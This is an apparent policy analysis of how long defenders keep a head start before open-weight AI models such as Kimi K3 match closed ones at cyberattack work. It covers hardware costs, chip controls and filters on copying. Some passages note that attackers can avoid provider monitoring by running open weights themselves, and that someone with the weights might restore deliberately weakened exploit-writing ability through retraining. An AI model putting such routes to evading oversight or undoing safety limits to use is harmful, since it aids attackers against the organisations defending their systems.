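Some defenders get only part of this period. Glasswing's first members had Mythos Preview in April, about seven months before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared. Those who joined in June had about five months, and an organisation that joined then and spent two months on contracts and setup might have three left.

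Each new closed model gives defenders another head start. But if a new one appears every few months, some organisations will still be fixing the flaws that the last one found when attackers get a free model that can find them too. Defenders can decide what to fix first by running the best current open model on their own internet-facing systems, because an attacker could find roughly the same flaws that day.

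### Where a slightly older model is good enough

AISI's estimates cover attack capability, and nobody has published an equally careful estimate for defence. Aspen Digital cites tests by Graphistry and Semgrep, which both sell security software. In those tests, GLM-5.2 compared well with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities, at half the cost. Hugging Face also used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the July break-in to its own systems, but that is only one real case.

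Many defensive jobs have a fixed level of difficulty, so once a model can do them correctly, a better model adds little. Examples include summarising an alert, spotting a login from an impossible location, and finding outdated software and default passwords, which account for many of the break-ins the NCSC describes. For this work, a model from several months ago is probably good enough, and its price may matter more than its ability.

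Defenders need to find the flaws in heavily tested software before attackers do. Mythos Preview led to about twelve times as many security fixes in Firefox as an earlier Anthropic model had. A browser maker therefore needs the strongest model it can get, while a hospital that doesn't write its own software can leave the search to its suppliers.

Kimi K3's failure to write full browser exploits hinders defenders less than attackers, because a defender can fix a flaw without proving that it allows a complete break-in. But without that proof, staff may struggle to decide which of several hundred flaws to fix first.

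### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Even compressed, Kimi K3's weights take 1.4 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre processor, has 141 gigabytes, so ten of them would barely hold the weights. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, which can run to a million tokens. Servers usually have eight such processors, so an organisation would need two servers. Newer processors have about twice as much memory, and eight of those could hold the model with memory left over.

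Maier explains that Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it is faster and cheaper to run than its size suggests. But the parameters it uses change from token to token, so all of them normally have to stay in memory. K3.1 Pro appears to have the same base, so it would need similar hardware.

The small Spark computers that a reader suggested for GLM-5.2 have 128 gigabytes of memory each. Eleven of them could hold Kimi K3's weights, with almost no memory to spare, but would probably run the model too slowly for an urgent investigation. A small organisation would have to compress the model further, which can make it less accurate, or choose a smaller one. Either way, the model it ran on its own premises would trail the closed frontier by more than AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months.

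These requirements also hold back some attackers. A government can easily buy two servers, but a small criminal group probably can't justify the cost and would use an online service instead. A company that runs the model for its customers can see their requests, though it may not check them. An attacker can keep their requests hidden from such a company by renting machines and installing the model themselves, in which case the cloud company may know only who paid.

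When an attacker runs an open-weight model themselves, the police have no developer to ask for a record of what the attacker did. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, urges the UK to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to these models before criminals routinely use them.

### What could change the gap

The leading open models are Chinese, so American limits on selling advanced chips to China could widen the gap. Maier reports that after Kimi K3's original training, Moonshot used substantially more computing power for K3.1 Pro's reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. With fewer chips, Moonshot might have needed longer to catch up with Mythos 5. But chip controls work slowly, because companies keep the chips they already have.

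Rising training costs could widen the gap even without new controls. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Companies that give their weights away may find it increasingly hard to pay for that training.

Limits on copying closed models might do less than their supporters hope. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of the most dangerous skills. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on such answers, that could explain why the model did well on ordinary tests but couldn't write full exploits.

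If so, preventing copying would mainly slow rivals' progress in general ability, which hacking also depends on. A developer can still teach a model hacking skills without a stronger model to copy, because a computer can check whether an exploit works. The filters may help preserve the gap, which is a reason to be cautious about removing them for many users.

Restrictions on using Chinese models would do little to stop attackers, as Amodei argued, but they could widen the gap for defenders. A hospital would have to use the best open model the law allowed, which might be much further behind the closed frontier.

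The gap also depends on whether a few companies keep releasing the weights of their best models. If Moonshot had withheld K3.1 Pro's weights, attackers could still have used its online service, but Moonshot could have monitored or blocked them. Moonshot released the weights but weakened the model's ability to write exploits, which restricts attackers less. Someone with the weights may be able to restore that ability with further training, but this takes effort and expertise that many criminals lack.

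Closed developers control when defenders' head start begins. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and gives it to defenders in March, and an equally good open model comes out in June. The defenders have a three-month head start. If the company can safely give the model to a few of them in January, those few have five months, even though the open model still comes out in June.
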